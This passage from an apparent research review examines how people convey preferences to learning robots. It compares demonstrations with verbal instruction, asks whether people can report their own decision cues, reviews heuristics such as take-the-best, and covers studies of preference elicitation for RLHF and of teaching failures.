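Words were as good as demonstrations when the teacher and learner saw the same features, but didn't help on average when they saw different ones. Teachers who couldn't see the colours had to write things like "top left corner is the best", which doesn't help in the next round, when the objects have moved. Demonstrations worked equally well in both cases.

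People also learned different things from demonstrations than from written messages. If a teacher collects a pink circle, the learner can't tell whether she wanted it because it was pink, because it was round, or both. The researchers fitted a model to learners' choices in the last three rounds to find out which features they went by. Those who had watched demonstrations gave more weight to circles in general. Only learners whose teacher wrote to them and saw the same features as they did gave the right weight to the most valuable combination of shape and colour. However, these teachers often mentioned this combination first and only much later, if at all, said that triangles were worthless.

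The teachers who demonstrated could have picked up a single object to show its value, because their own score in the replay didn't count. Most of them played for the highest score instead. Their scores did not differ significantly from those of people who played alone and saw the values, and there was no clear teaching strategy in the rounds where they scored less. This counts against a robot designed to assume that people choose demonstrations for what they teach. If people mostly just do the task when asked to demonstrate it, the robot has to infer on its own which features mattered, which strengthens the case for having people tell it in words.

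A larger study, *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023), varied how complicated the lesson was. Objects differed in colour, shape and whether they were solid or hollow, and each was worth plus or minus one point. In the simplest version, one feature decided the value. In a harder one, the good objects might be the "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes". After ten rounds, the learners in 208 pairs gave the value of each of the eight kinds of object. Based on the researchers' statistical model, learners who got messages had 1.2 times the odds of a right answer as those who watched demonstrations when the rule was simplest, and about 3.6 times the odds when it was hardest. Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to settle on simpler rules than the true one, though this difference was small.

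These results suggest that a person could teach a simple rule like "avoid the laptop" about as well by showing as by telling, if she gives several demonstrations with the objects in different places. A more complex rule, like "avoid the laptop unless the lid is closed", would probably be much easier to say than to demonstrate.

In a second experiment, with 284 pairs, Sumers and colleagues again hid the objects' features from some teachers. This made teaching by message much less effective but hardly affected teaching by demonstration. Three quarters of demonstrations (1,078 of 1,430) got the highest score possible in the round. For the harder of the two rules, teachers who demonstrated found the game easy, while their learners found it hard. With messages, teachers and learners both found it easy if the teacher could see the features and hard if she couldn't.

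Words have some advantage over demonstrations even without the rich language that people already share, at least between neural networks that train together. In *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023) tested this with pairs of networks that had to invent their own signals. The student network had to pick the most valuable of three coloured shapes. Demonstrations worked better on new cases when there were three colours and three shapes, but messages worked better when there were more of each. Messages also held up better when the teacher had seen few examples in training. With the least training data, students that saw demonstrations did no better than chance, while those that got messages did well above it.

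A person teaching a robot is often in the position of the teachers who couldn't see the colours. She doesn't know which features the robot has, and it may not have one for what she wants to describe. In Masked IRL, a language model matches the word "laptop" to the right three of the robot's 19 numbers. But if she asks the robot to avoid a wet patch on the table, none of the 19 describes the patch, so no mask can mark it as relevant.

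### How well people can report their own cues

Teachers in these games could read the values off a screen, but someone who tells a robot what she wants has to know it herself. Psychologists have long doubted that people know why they choose as they do. *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) traces much of this doubt to studies by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in 1977. Participants in those studies could not say accurately what had influenced them when they judged the quality of a film or decided which socks to buy.

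Newer studies measure this more precisely, and one found that people know a good deal about how they weigh features. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described by nine features in a table. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight each person gave each feature, then asked participants to report their own weights. The correlation between each person's estimated and reported weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. For homes, 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44.

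People were less good at saying how they had combined the features. The researchers distinguished six methods, which differed in whether a person went by a single feature, weighted several equally, or looked only at which option was better on each. Between 35% and 47% of people identified their own method correctly, compared with 17% by chance. A learner could therefore put some trust in a person's statement about which features matter to her, but less in a statement that she always goes by the most important one.

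To test whether people could have worked out their weights just by looking back at their own choices, the researchers showed each person's choices to someone else and paid that observer for accuracy. The observers' reports correlated with the estimated weights at about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the figures for the people who had made the choices. People seem to know something about their reasons that others can't easily see in their choices. But the researchers checked the reports against weights estimated from those same choices, so a learner that had all 100 could make the same estimate without asking. Reports should help most when the learner has seen only a few choices, as with the robot and its single path.

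Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. Their participants, some of them parents, made 14 choices, each among three imaginary high schools that differed on features such as graduation rate and average test scores. They then said what percentage of their decisions had depended on each feature. Across four studies, the average correlation between these stated weights and the weights estimated from their choices was between 0.34 and 0.54. The two sets of weights predicted different choices in 16% to 21% of decisions.

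These correlations are far lower than those for homes, but the two sets measure different things. For each feature, Cash and Oppenheimer tested whether people who claimed to give it more weight than others actually did so. The study of homes tested whether each person correctly reported the relative weights of their own features, which is closer to what a robot with one owner needs to know. Estimating weights from 14 choices also adds noise. In the first school study, even simulated people who knew their weights perfectly reached only 0.79. Real people reached 0.52, leaving a sizeable gap that noise can't explain.

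The study of homes may in turn have made the task too easy. Cash and Oppenheimer argue that making more than 100 choices can push people towards simple rules they wouldn't normally use, and a simple rule is probably easier to report. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* concedes this possibility, but notes that people who weighed many features also reported them fairly well. It also warns that real choices seldom come with their features laid out in a table, and that people may not want to admit, even to themselves, that social biases influence them. Accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits the researchers measured, including how much insight people thought they had, predicted who would be accurate, so a robot can't use a person's confidence to decide whether to believe her.

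All these studies test whether people can report the cues they used, whereas an instruction to a robot is supposed to convey the cues they want it to use. If the owner who steers by the edge of the table tells the robot to stay away from the laptop, she misreports how she steers but gives the right instruction. When a parent says that graduation rates matter most but chooses by test scores, we can't tell from the mismatch whether she misreported what she wants or chose badly by her own standards.

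How people feel about their choices afterwards could help settle this. Cash and Oppenheimer give the example of a car buyer who tells the salesman she wants to drive off-road but really cares about fuel, and who regrets her Jeep each time she fills the tank. In one of their studies, people whose stated weights matched their choices better, by some measures, were also more satisfied with what they chose. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive. It fits both explanations, since people could be dissatisfied because they described their wishes wrongly or because they failed to act on them.

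## Do people choose by a few cues, and does modelling this help a learner?

If a robot's owner hasn't told it what matters, or has told it badly, it must infer this from her choices. It will interpret them better if it correctly models the kind of rule she uses. The accuracy tests for take-the-best used simulated people, so they couldn't show whether real people follow the rule. Psychologists have since tested that in the laboratory.

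### Laboratory tests of take-the-best

Because a weighted sum can produce the same choices as take-the-best, many experimenters hide the cues and make people click or pay to see each one. They can then check whether people look up the cues in the order take-the-best predicts and stop when it predicts they will.

Bröder (2000), in *Assessing the empirical validity of the "Take-The-Best" heuristic*, charged people for information and classified more of them as using Take-The-Best when the price was high. Newell and Shanks (2003) ran three experiments and found the rule more common when information was expensive, when people knew the validities of the cues, and when the right answer did not depend on chance. But people differed widely, and much of their behaviour broke the rule, especially its condition for when to stop searching.

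Memory load has a similar effect to price. *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference* (Binz, Gershman and colleagues, 2022) reviews an experiment by Bröder and Schiffer in which people had to recall the cues. Take-the-best fitted 72% of them when a second task loaded their memory and 56% when it didn't. The usual explanation is that adding up cues takes more mental effort than following one. *Challenging some common beliefs* (Bröder and Newell, 2008), a review of the authors' own experiments, questions whether adding up does take more effort.

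People also adapt their rule to the task and to the feedback they get. In a 2006 study by Rieskamp and Otto, people began by weighing and adding the cues. They slowly moved to take-the-best in an environment where one cue could outweigh all the lesser ones, but settled on a weighted sum where the lesser cues could together outweigh it. Other researchers reanalysed the data and found that a mixture of both rules described people in the first environment better than take-the-best alone. In another experiment, most people used take-the-best when the feedback showed only which option was better, but a weighted sum when it showed how good each option was.

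When people can see all the cues for free, most studies find few users of take-the-best. Bergert and Nosofsky's 2007 study is one of the exceptions. Its participants gave a single feature more than half the total weight.

The share of people who use each strategy also depends heavily on the study. In a task where people predict the weather from a few tarot cards, one team found that 85% of participants learned only from the cases that showed a single card. Another team used the same kind of task and found that 86% combined all the cards.

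When a robot learns from comparisons, its owner watches two whole paths on a screen, pays nothing to see their features and has little to remember. Take-the-best has the least support under these conditions. A robot that assumed from the start that its owner goes through cues in a fixed order would be going against most of the evidence, though it might do better with an owner who is tired or distracted.

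### When each rule should appear

Binz and colleagues try to explain these mixed results by working out which rule would be best for someone with limited mental resources. They trained neural networks on made-up tasks in which two options differed on four features. The weights of the features stayed the same for ten choices, and after each choice the network learned which option had been better. Training minimised

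prediction error + β · description length,

where the description length is the number of bits needed to specify the network. At β = 0 the network can be as complicated as it likes, while a higher β forces it to be simple.

The simple networks learned different rules depending on what information they were given beforehand. A network given the features in order of importance used only the first one. A network given the good direction for each feature, but not the order, weighted them all equally, which amounts to tallying. A network given neither learned a separate weight for each feature. Networks with no limit on their complexity tended to use the simple rules only in the first few choices, so limited resources are a necessary part of the explanation.

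Knowledge has this effect because someone who knows that higher values are always better can add them up before seeing any results. If she knows only the features' order of importance, she has to learn whether the top feature helps or hurts, rather than learning this for all four.

The researchers then tested the predictions on students, who had to say which of two aliens would win a sports contest. Each student did 30 tasks of ten choices, was shown all the features and got feedback after every choice.

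| What the students knew | Features | Predicted rule | Students it fitted best | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of importance | 4 | Use the top feature | 23 of 28 | 68% |
| Which direction is good | 4 | Weigh all features equally | 24 of 24 | 74% |
| Neither | 2 | Weigh each feature separately | 22 of 27 | 72% |

These results strongly support simple rules when information is free, with two qualifications. The features were numbers that nearly always differed, so the students never had to go down a list. The experiment therefore tested only the first step of take-the-best. Also, when the researchers added their own model to the comparison in the first experiment, it described 12 of the 28 students better than the one-feature rule did. Those students seem to have used somewhat more complex strategies.

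The third experiment also shows how hard it is to learn the importance of cues from feedback. The researchers first ran it with four features, but a substantial number of students did little better than chance, so they reduced the number of features to two. In all three experiments, students improved within a task but not from one task to the next. A person who uses take-the-best may therefore check cues in a poor order, particularly if nobody has told her the right one.

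The robot's owner doesn't fit any row of the table. She presumably knows both that more distance from the laptop is better and that the laptop matters most to her. She also doesn't have to learn her own weights from feedback, as in the alien task. The theory does suggest that how a designer presents the paths can affect which rule she uses. If the screen lists the features in order of importance, she may go by the top one and ignore the rest.

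### Simple rules as extreme priors

Take-the-best and tallying predicted new cases better than regression in the twenty datasets, so Gigerenzer and Brighton concluded that ignoring information can help. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) dispute this in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*. They prove that a Bayesian learner would arrive at either rule if its prior beliefs were so strong that some of the data could not affect it.

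Their starting point is ridge regression, which picks the weights w that minimise

‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖².

X records which option each cue favours in each comparison, and y records which option was better. The first term measures how badly the weights fit the data, and the second penalises large weights. The penalty is equivalent to a prior belief that each weight comes from a bell curve around zero with standard deviation η, where θ = σ²/η² and σ² is the variance of the noise. A smaller η means a stronger prior.

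To get tallying, Parpart and colleagues add that the learner knows the direction of each cue, so it uses only one half of the bell curve. As η shrinks towards zero, all the weights shrink too, but their ratios approach 1. For example, suppose the data on their own suggest a weight of 0.6 for a strong cue and 0.2 for each of two weak ones. If the estimates are independent and each has a standard error of 0.1, the learner ends up with these average weights:

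| η | Strong cue | Each weak cue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (flat prior) | 0.60 | 0.21 | 2.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.0105 | 0.0087 | 1.2 |
| 0.001 | 0.00082 | 0.00081 | 1.02 |

The strong cue outweighs the two weak ones together in the top two rows, but they outweigh it in the bottom two, as they would in tallying. Only the ratio of the weights affects which option wins.

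Take-the-best needs another model, with a prior that suppresses information about how the cues vary together. In the limit, each cue's weight depends only on its own validity. The learner then follows the cue with the largest weight among those that differ between the options. But the researchers had to add this last step separately, and if the learner instead counts how many cues favour each option, the same prior gives tallying. So the prior explains why take-the-best ignores correlations between cues, but its reliance on a single cue comes from the added step.

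Some learners fall between the extremes, using all the data but tempering it with a moderate prior. Parpart and colleagues tested these on the same twenty datasets, training them on 10, 20 or 115 comparisons. A moderate prior beat both tallying and regression in every dataset at every size. Ordinary regression also beat tallying here, because the researchers supplied each cue's direction, so regression could not get it wrong. In a separate analysis of house prices, take-the-best did better than regression after 20 comparisons and worse after 100.

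I think this shows that simple rules predict well because they stand in for sensible prior beliefs, but it doesn't show how people think. A person may use take-the-best because a moderate prior is too hard to compute, or she may use a subtler method that produces similar choices. Parpart and colleagues leave both possibilities open. If she does go down a list of cues, the robot should model the list, even though another method would have served her better.

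### How people say they would allocate a kidney

All of these experiments have right answers, but Keswani and colleagues (2025) interviewed people about a question that has none, which is how to decide which of two patients should get an available kidney. Participants described several simple rules. Some treated the number of dependents as yes-or-no, so that a patient with one child counted the same as a patient with four. Others counted the features in favour of each patient and chose the one with more. One participant worried that AI systems "don't think like a human" and might rank priorities differently.

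Interviews show what people believe about their own decisions. In the study of homes and films, fewer than half could identify how they had combined the features, so the accounts of kidney decisions may also be inaccurate. The accounts are still useful as a list of rules that a learner should be able to represent, including some that a standard weighted sum can't, such as a threshold on the number of dependents.

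In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) built a learner that works out from a person's choices which rules she uses to simplify the information about each patient. In their model, she decides in two stages. She first edits each feature, perhaps by ignoring it, applying a threshold, or letting each further unit count for less. Then she combines the edited features and compares the patients.

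The model follows from five assumptions about the probability that she picks one option over another:

1. It makes no difference which option she sees first.
2. If we know how likely she is to pick A over B and B over C, we can calculate how likely she is to pick A over C.
3. For any option and any probability between 0 and 1, there is another option against which she would pick the first with that probability.
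4. If we know the effect of changing each of two features separately, we can calculate the effect of changing both.
5. Alternatively, the fourth assumption may hold only once we fix certain background features, which can affect how the others count.

The first three imply that each option has a score, and that her choice depends on the difference between scores. With the fourth, the score is a sum of edited features:

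P(x₁ over x₂) = σ( Σ hᵢ(x₁ᵢ) − Σ hᵢ(x₂ᵢ) ).

Here hᵢ is the editing rule for feature i, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any difference into a probability. With the usual logistic curve, someone who picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time will pick A over C 88% of the time. If every hᵢ is a straight line, the model becomes the standard weighted sum. If the fifth assumption replaces the fourth, the editing rules can vary with the background features.

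Cousins and colleagues call these assumptions weaker than the classical ones, but the assumptions still exclude some of the simple choosers described earlier. One example is the robot's owner who follows an ordered list and slips 5% of the time. If she ranks A above C and C above B, she picks A over B 95% of the time, B over C 5% of the time, and A over C 95% of the time. If she instead ranks C above A and A above B, the first two figures stay the same but the third becomes 5%. The first two figures therefore don't determine the third, which breaks the second assumption, so the model can learn her ranking but not her pattern of slips.

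### Equal accuracy with a truer process

The researchers tested the model on existing data from two studies, in which 15 and 40 people made many choices between pairs of patients. The first study described patients by their dependents, the years of life they would gain, how much they drank and their past crimes. The second used elderly dependents, years gained, time on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant and obesity. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person, using 70% of the choices to train it and the rest to test it. They also simulated five people who followed rules from the interviews. The table gives the share of test choices that each method predicted correctly, for the two-stage model and six of its ten rivals:

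| Method | First study | Second study | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression (weighted sum) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Drift-diffusion model (also uses response times) | 89% | 88% | not tested |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Additive model with smooth curves | 87% | 84% | 88% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

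For real people, the two-stage model is no better than a plain weighted sum. It clearly beats the weighted sum only for the simulated people, whose rules it was designed to capture, and even for them the smooth curves come within a point of it. Either real people use thresholds less than they say, or the studies seldom included pairs of patients for which using thresholds would change the choice.

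One participant in the first study illustrates what the model can add. The model predicted 78% of this person's choices and the weighted sum predicted 76%, a difference well within the spread between repeated tests. But the model also showed that having one dependent instead of none mattered far more than having two instead of one, and that years of life gained counted only for patients without dependents. The weighted sum captured neither pattern. An explanation based on it would give each additional dependent the same weight, and this participant would probably disagree.

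A more accurate model of how people choose could matter most when the learner meets cases unlike its training data. Suppose a person gives a patient one point for having any dependents and two points for having waited over six years. In the training data, patients have zero, one or two dependents, equally often. The straight line that best fits her points for dependents rises by half a point per dependent. A learner that uses this line and scores waiting time as she does will predict all her choices in the training data, except where she is indifferent. If only one patient has waited over six years, the two points for waiting outweigh any difference in dependents. Otherwise, both she and the learner favour a patient with dependents over one without.

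Now suppose the first patient has six dependents and a short wait, and the second has one dependent and a long wait. The person picks the second patient, by 3 points to 1. The learner had perfect accuracy in training, but it gives the first patient 3 points and the second 2.5, so it picks the first.

The danger grows if the system then searches for high-scoring options, as a robot with a learned reward function does. The search will often lead to extreme values that the person never compared. Cousins and colleagues tested their models on held-out choices of the same kind as the training choices, so their figures can't show how much a more accurate model of how people choose would help in such cases. The example of the recorded walks also shows that a model can predict people better and still be worse for inferring what they want.

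The word "faithful" also raises a difficulty. Cousins and colleagues say their assumptions describe an ideal process that a person would prefer to follow, and accept that real decisions sometimes depart from it. They ask whether a system built on these assumptions matches how people decide or an idealised version of it. If the system is to allocate kidneys on a person's behalf, the idealised version may be closer to the cues that person intends to use, but then accuracy on their actual choices is the wrong test.

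### Starting from a simple rule

A learner that doesn't know whether people use simple rules can treat such a rule as a first guess. Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love, in *Robust priors for regularized regression*, replace the penalty in ridge regression so that it pulls the weights towards a simple rule instead of towards zero:

‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w − w_prior‖².

The weights in w_prior are all the same size for tallying, while for take-the-best they double with each step up the cue ranking. The method estimates each cue's direction and rank from the training data, then fits the full regression. With little data the learner stays close to the simple rule, and with more data it can move away from that rule.

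The researchers tested this on the twenty datasets, with 50 training comparisons each. Ordinary ridge regression did well with a suitable penalty, but its accuracy fell towards chance as the penalty grew, because all its weights went to zero. With a simple rule as the prior, a penalty that was far too large did little harm, because the learner then followed the rule. A prior made by shuffling the regression weights did not protect accuracy in this way. The result also held for classifying breast tumours as malignant or benign from nine features of their cells.

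The gain is therefore mostly protection against a badly chosen penalty. This helps a robot with few comparisons, which can't easily tell how strong its prior should be. But these tests involved predicting facts, such as which tumours were malignant, not anyone's preferences. A prior with doubling weights would also leave an earlier problem unsolved. Although the robot would start with a sensible ranking of the owner's features, it would still expect her to make fewer mistakes on the features she ranks highest.

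### Aiming for what the person would accept

Herbert Simon held that people settle for what is good enough. If so, a demonstration shows a robot only what the person finds acceptable, and a robot that treats it as nearly perfect will copy its flaws or infer false reasons for them. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, propose that the robot try to do better than the demonstration on every feature at once.

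The method describes each path by a set of costs, such as its length or how much the mug tilts. For each cost k, it measures how far the robot is from beating the person by a comfortable margin:

shortfall = max(0, αₖ · (robot's cost − person's cost) + 1).

The margin is 1/αₖ. Suppose the person's path is 100 centimetres long and α is 0.2 per centimetre, so the margin is 5 centimetres. A robot's path of 97 centimetres still has a shortfall of 0.4, while one of 90 has none. Training minimises the sum of the shortfalls over all the costs. If the sum reaches zero, the robot's path is better on every cost, so it must be acceptable to anyone who accepted the person's path, however she weights them.

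This avoids the question of how she combines her cues, because she would also prefer a path that is better on every feature if she compared features in order or counted how many favour each path. But the robot must already know which features matter and whether more or less of each is better. If distance from the laptop isn't among its features, its path can be better than hers on length, height and tilt and still carry the coffee over the keyboard.

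Shah and colleagues tested the method in five simulated control tasks, with 100 mostly poor demonstrations for each. They measured how often the robot beat a demonstration on every cost, compared with how often one demonstration beat another. Most rival methods scored close to zero in most tasks because they reduced a few costs while others grew. One rival learned to balance a pole almost perfectly, but moved its cart much more than the demonstrations did. The new method was more consistent, although a rival had the highest score in three of the five tasks.

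Human demonstrations were harder to learn from. People landed a simulated spacecraft with a game controller and scored 173 points on average. The best version of the method scored 193, and five rivals scored between −569 and −75. The method's four other versions scored between −487 and 6, so it doesn't work reliably with people yet. "Acceptable" in these tests also means better on the listed costs, since the players didn't judge the landings.

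### Changing how people answer

A designer can try to get people to choose the way a model assumes they do, rather than change the model to fit them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with comparisons of short paths in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system on such comparisons. Most learners assume that people prefer the path that collects more reward along the way. An alternative assumption is that people judge by regret, which is how far the path's decisions fall short of the best possible ones.

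Reward so far and regret can rank the same two paths differently. In the researchers' driving game, each move costs a point, a coin earns one point and reaching the goal earns 50. A car starts six moves from the goal. On the first path, it makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins, for a total of −1. On the second, it makes three moves towards the goal and collects nothing, for −3. The first path has the higher reward so far, but after taking it the car can finish with at most 40 points overall, compared with 44 after the second. The first path therefore has a regret of 4 and the second has none.

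The researchers taught everyone the points, then tried three ways of influencing their answers. In the first, the screen showed either the reward or the regret of each path. This shifted people's answers significantly towards the measure shown and improved the learned rewards, but a designer can show these figures only if she already knows the reward function.

The second was training, with ten people in each group. People trained to judge by reward or by regret did so significantly more than untrained people, but training them to judge by reward made the learned reward function worse. The researchers attribute this to the limits of what can be learned from such judgements. When people moved from the driving game they had trained in to a different game, those trained on reward still judged by it, but those trained on regret judged by it no more than the control group did. The researchers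 suspect that the calculations had tired them out. The control group was also already close to judging by regret, which left less room for improvement.

The third and easiest way was to change the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved people slightly but significantly towards reward. Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" had no significant effect. In a version of the game with an element of chance, a question meant to make people consider where a path ended unintentionally moved them significantly towards regret. Each group had only nine or ten people, so these experiments could easily have missed small effects.

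These methods change what people add up, but none of them tests whether someone who considers features one at a time, in order, can learn to weigh them against each other. Experiments by Binz and colleagues suggest this change is possible, since what students knew about the features strongly affected how many they used.

Influencing people's answers is also riskier when they haven't been given the values. In the driving game, everyone had learned the same points, so a new question could change only how people used them. The owner of the robot arm has no such points, so if the robot asks her which path has better immediate outcomes, she may leave out things she cares about, such as whether the arm ends up blocking her way.

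## Do demonstrations single out the features people mean?

However a person chooses, a robot can learn what she means from her demonstrations only if they rule out the other lessons it might draw. Teachers in Shafto and colleagues' rectangle game did this very well by marking opposite corners, but everyone playing knew the answer was a rectangle. In *When teaching breaks down*, Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues (2018) tested teachers whose learners didn't know what kind of answer to look for.

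### A machine with five blocks

The machine in their first study came with five blocks and started whenever blocks B and E were both on top of it, whatever else was there. The researchers told 20 people this rule and asked each for 3 to 20 examples that would teach it to someone who knew nothing about the machine. The teachers gave 8.2 examples on average, and only two stopped at three. They rated their confidence that a learner would get the rule at 6.05 out of 7 on average, and nobody rated it below 5.

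Each teacher's examples then went to ten learners, 200 in all. The learners judged which of the 31 possible combinations of blocks would start the machine and explained how it worked. Half made at most one mistake. The other half got 70.6% of the combinations right, so they had learned something but not the rule. In their explanations, 104 learners gave the right rule, 42 named the wrong blocks, and 45 cited the wrong kind of feature, such as the distance between the blocks or whether they formed an English word.

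The spelling guess is less odd than it sounds, because B and E spell "be". A teacher who had thought of that guess could have shown the machine running with B, C and E on top.

Learners' scores depended significantly on which teacher they had, so careless learners can't be the whole explanation. The teachers may have picked poor examples, or good ones that didn't address the hypotheses learners were considering. To find out which, Aboody and colleagues gave the same examples to a simulated learner and varied which hypotheses it considered.

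The smallest space had 30 hypotheses, each naming one block or joining two with "and" or "or". Adding longer rules of the same kind, such as "A and B and C", made no difference to the results. The researchers then allowed rules that mix "and" with "or", such as "B, together with either E or C", which made 120 hypotheses. They also compared a learner that expects the examples to come from a teacher with one that only checks which rules fit. The table gives the number of teachers, out of 20, whose examples made the learner more than 95% sure of the right rule:

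| Hypotheses considered | Learner that expects a teacher | Learner that only checks which rules fit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | 13 |
| 120 | 5 | 2 |

Increasing the number of hypotheses from 30 to 120 reduced the number of teachers the learner interpreted correctly by ten or eleven. Dropping the assumption that they were teaching reduced it by only two or three. In this task, the set of explanations the learner could consider mattered much more than whether it read the examples literally or as teaching.

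The teachers also left out the demonstrations needed to exclude the mixed rules. To exclude "B, together with either E or C", a teacher has to show that B and C don't start the machine without E. A teacher who already knows that C is irrelevant has little reason to think of showing this.

### Learners who had seen similar machines

None of the 120 hypotheses mentions spacing or spelling, so the simulation doesn't reproduce the mistake that 45 learners made. In the second study, which addressed that mistake directly, another 200 people learned how two other machines worked before they saw the same examples. One had three blocks, one of which started it, and the other needed three of its six blocks.

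| Explanation the learner gave | First study | After seeing similar machines |
|---|---|---|
| The right rule | 104 | 150 |
| Blocks, but the wrong ones | 42 | 39 |
| The wrong kind of feature | 45 | 7 |
| Nothing informative | 9 | 4 |

Learners now judged 92% of the combinations correctly, compared with about 85% in the first study. The teaching hadn't changed, so the improvement must come from what the learners were ready to consider. However, learners also saw from the six-block machine that a machine can need several blocks at once, which is part of the answer, and some of the gain may come from this hint.

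A fifth of the learners still named the wrong blocks, so even many people looking for the right kind of rule needed more examples. The online format may also have kept teachers from giving some kinds of example. The journal version, *When naïve pedagogy breaks down* (2023), keeps the original diagnosis in its subtitle: adults "rationally decide how to teach, but misrepresent learners' beliefs".

### The curse of knowledge

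People who know something often have difficulty imagining what it is like not to know it, which psychologists and economists call the "curse of knowledge". This difficulty can persist even in conversation. Aboody and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Michelene Chi and others, in which college students taught younger pupils about blood circulation for up to two hours. The tutors could ask questions throughout, but they still overestimated how much the pupils knew and missed some of their misconceptions.

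A teacher might work out what a learner could believe by remembering her own earlier guesses, or she might have to invent plausible wrong answers. If teachers rely on memory, people who have only just learned something should teach it best. The teachers in the block study had no earlier guesses to remember, because the researchers told them the rule at the start. The owner of the robot arm has none either, because she has always known that she doesn't want coffee on her laptop.

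Teachers do keep track of their learners in some ways. *Teachers recruit mentalizing regions to represent learners' beliefs* (2023) reports that activity in teachers' brain regions for social reasoning followed how strongly learners believed the right answer. The learners in that study had to work out a hidden shape on a canvas, so the teachers knew what kind of answer the learners were considering. A teacher can notice that a learner is getting closer to the right answer without knowing which wrong answers the learner is still considering.

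A demonstrator may also stop thinking about the learner altogether and act out of habit. Bass, Colantonio and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Children's sensitivity to automatic behavior relates to pedagogical reasoning* that teachers do this more often than they hold false beliefs about a learner. It seems quite likely in someone recording her fiftieth demonstration for a robot.

### Counting what a teacher has to exclude

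Suppose a learner starts with the 30 simple rules about blocks but can also notice whether the blocks touch. Each rule then has three versions: one requires the blocks to touch, one requires them to be apart, and one ignores whether they touch. That makes 90 hypotheses. A second irrelevant feature like this raises the total to 270, and ten such features raise it to about 1.8 million.

A single example can exclude many of these. If the machine runs while the blocks touch, every version that requires them to be apart is wrong. But if the blocks touch in every example, "B and E" and "B and E, touching" both fit, and more examples of the same sort won't show which is right. Each irrelevant feature that stays the same whenever the machine runs doubles the number of rules that fit. With ten such features, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the B-and-E rule fit, and the teacher means only one. Examples in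 which the machine stays off because B or E is missing don't help, since all 1,024 versions require both blocks.

The number of features is not fatal in itself. Suppose there are n irrelevant features, and each varies at random with even odds, independently of the others. After m examples in which the machine runs, the expected number that have never changed is

n · 2^(1 − m).

If features vary at random, 11 examples are enough to narrow 1,000 features down to about one, and 21 are enough for a million. But a person demonstrating at her own table doesn't vary things at random. The lamp, the tablecloth and the chair may stay in the same place through all 21 demonstrations. She rules out only the features she thinks to vary and those that happen to change.

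### What this predicts for machines

Machines can represent features that no person would consider, such as the value of a single pixel in a camera image. If the argument holds, people will therefore often be confident in demonstrations from which a machine could learn many wrong rules. This remains a prediction, because Aboody and colleagues studied only human learners. Even when many rules fit a demonstration, a machine that favours the same simple rules as people may still pick the intended one.

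A robot that expects to be taught should be misled more than a literal one when the teacher overlooks a feature. Suppose blocks B and E start the machine whether or not they touch, but they are touching in all five examples in which it runs. A learner that only checks which rules fit has no reason to prefer "B and E, touching" to "B and E". Another learner might treat the five examples as random draws from the arrangements that start the machine. If the blocks touch in half of the arrangements allowed by the wider rule, the examples are 2⁵ = 32 times as probable under the narrower one. A learner that expects a teacher should favour the narrower rule even more, because a teacher who meant the wider one would have taken care to show the blocks apart. This reasoning is sound only if the teacher thought of spacing. Expecting a teacher helped in the simulation because the learner there considered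 only rules about blocks, which the teacher also had in mind.

Studies of people who teach machines are consistent with the prediction. *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching* (2020) reports that some non-experts thought being consistent meant giving a system several identical examples. Even people who changed their approach in a second round did so to keep the background constant, which makes it harder for the system to tell the object from the background. *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2019) lists near-identical demonstrations as a common failure in robot teaching, and attributes them to teachers misjudging what the learner can already do. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020) cites earlier work in which people could not teach simple learning programs to follow a trail on a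 grid of nine squares. These findings concern how people teach, so to test the prediction, researchers would also have to measure which unintended features the machine learned and whether the teacher had thought of them.

Demonstrations can also fail because the machine has too few features. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (2018) shows that when teacher and learner use different features, demonstrations alone can't generally guarantee that the learner will perform well under the true reward. It proposes that the teacher also supply features. This could mean telling a human learner that some quantity matters, or installing another sensor on a robot.

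If a machine considers too many features, its designer can try to narrow its hypothesis space, as the similar machines did for people. Merker and colleagues use a language model to estimate which features a person is likely to care about in a task, and their robot looks for gaps in her demonstrations mainly among those features. This should exclude many features that would never occur to her, but it could also exclude an unusual one that she cares about.

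### Teachers who simplify on purpose

People may also leave things out deliberately. Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, asked 151 people to teach sets of three short bead patterns, using one ten-bead necklace for each set. For the patterns 000, 11 and 001, where the digits stand for two colours, the necklace 0000000111 is a good choice because only 13 other sets of patterns could have produced it, compared with 46 for 0001100011.

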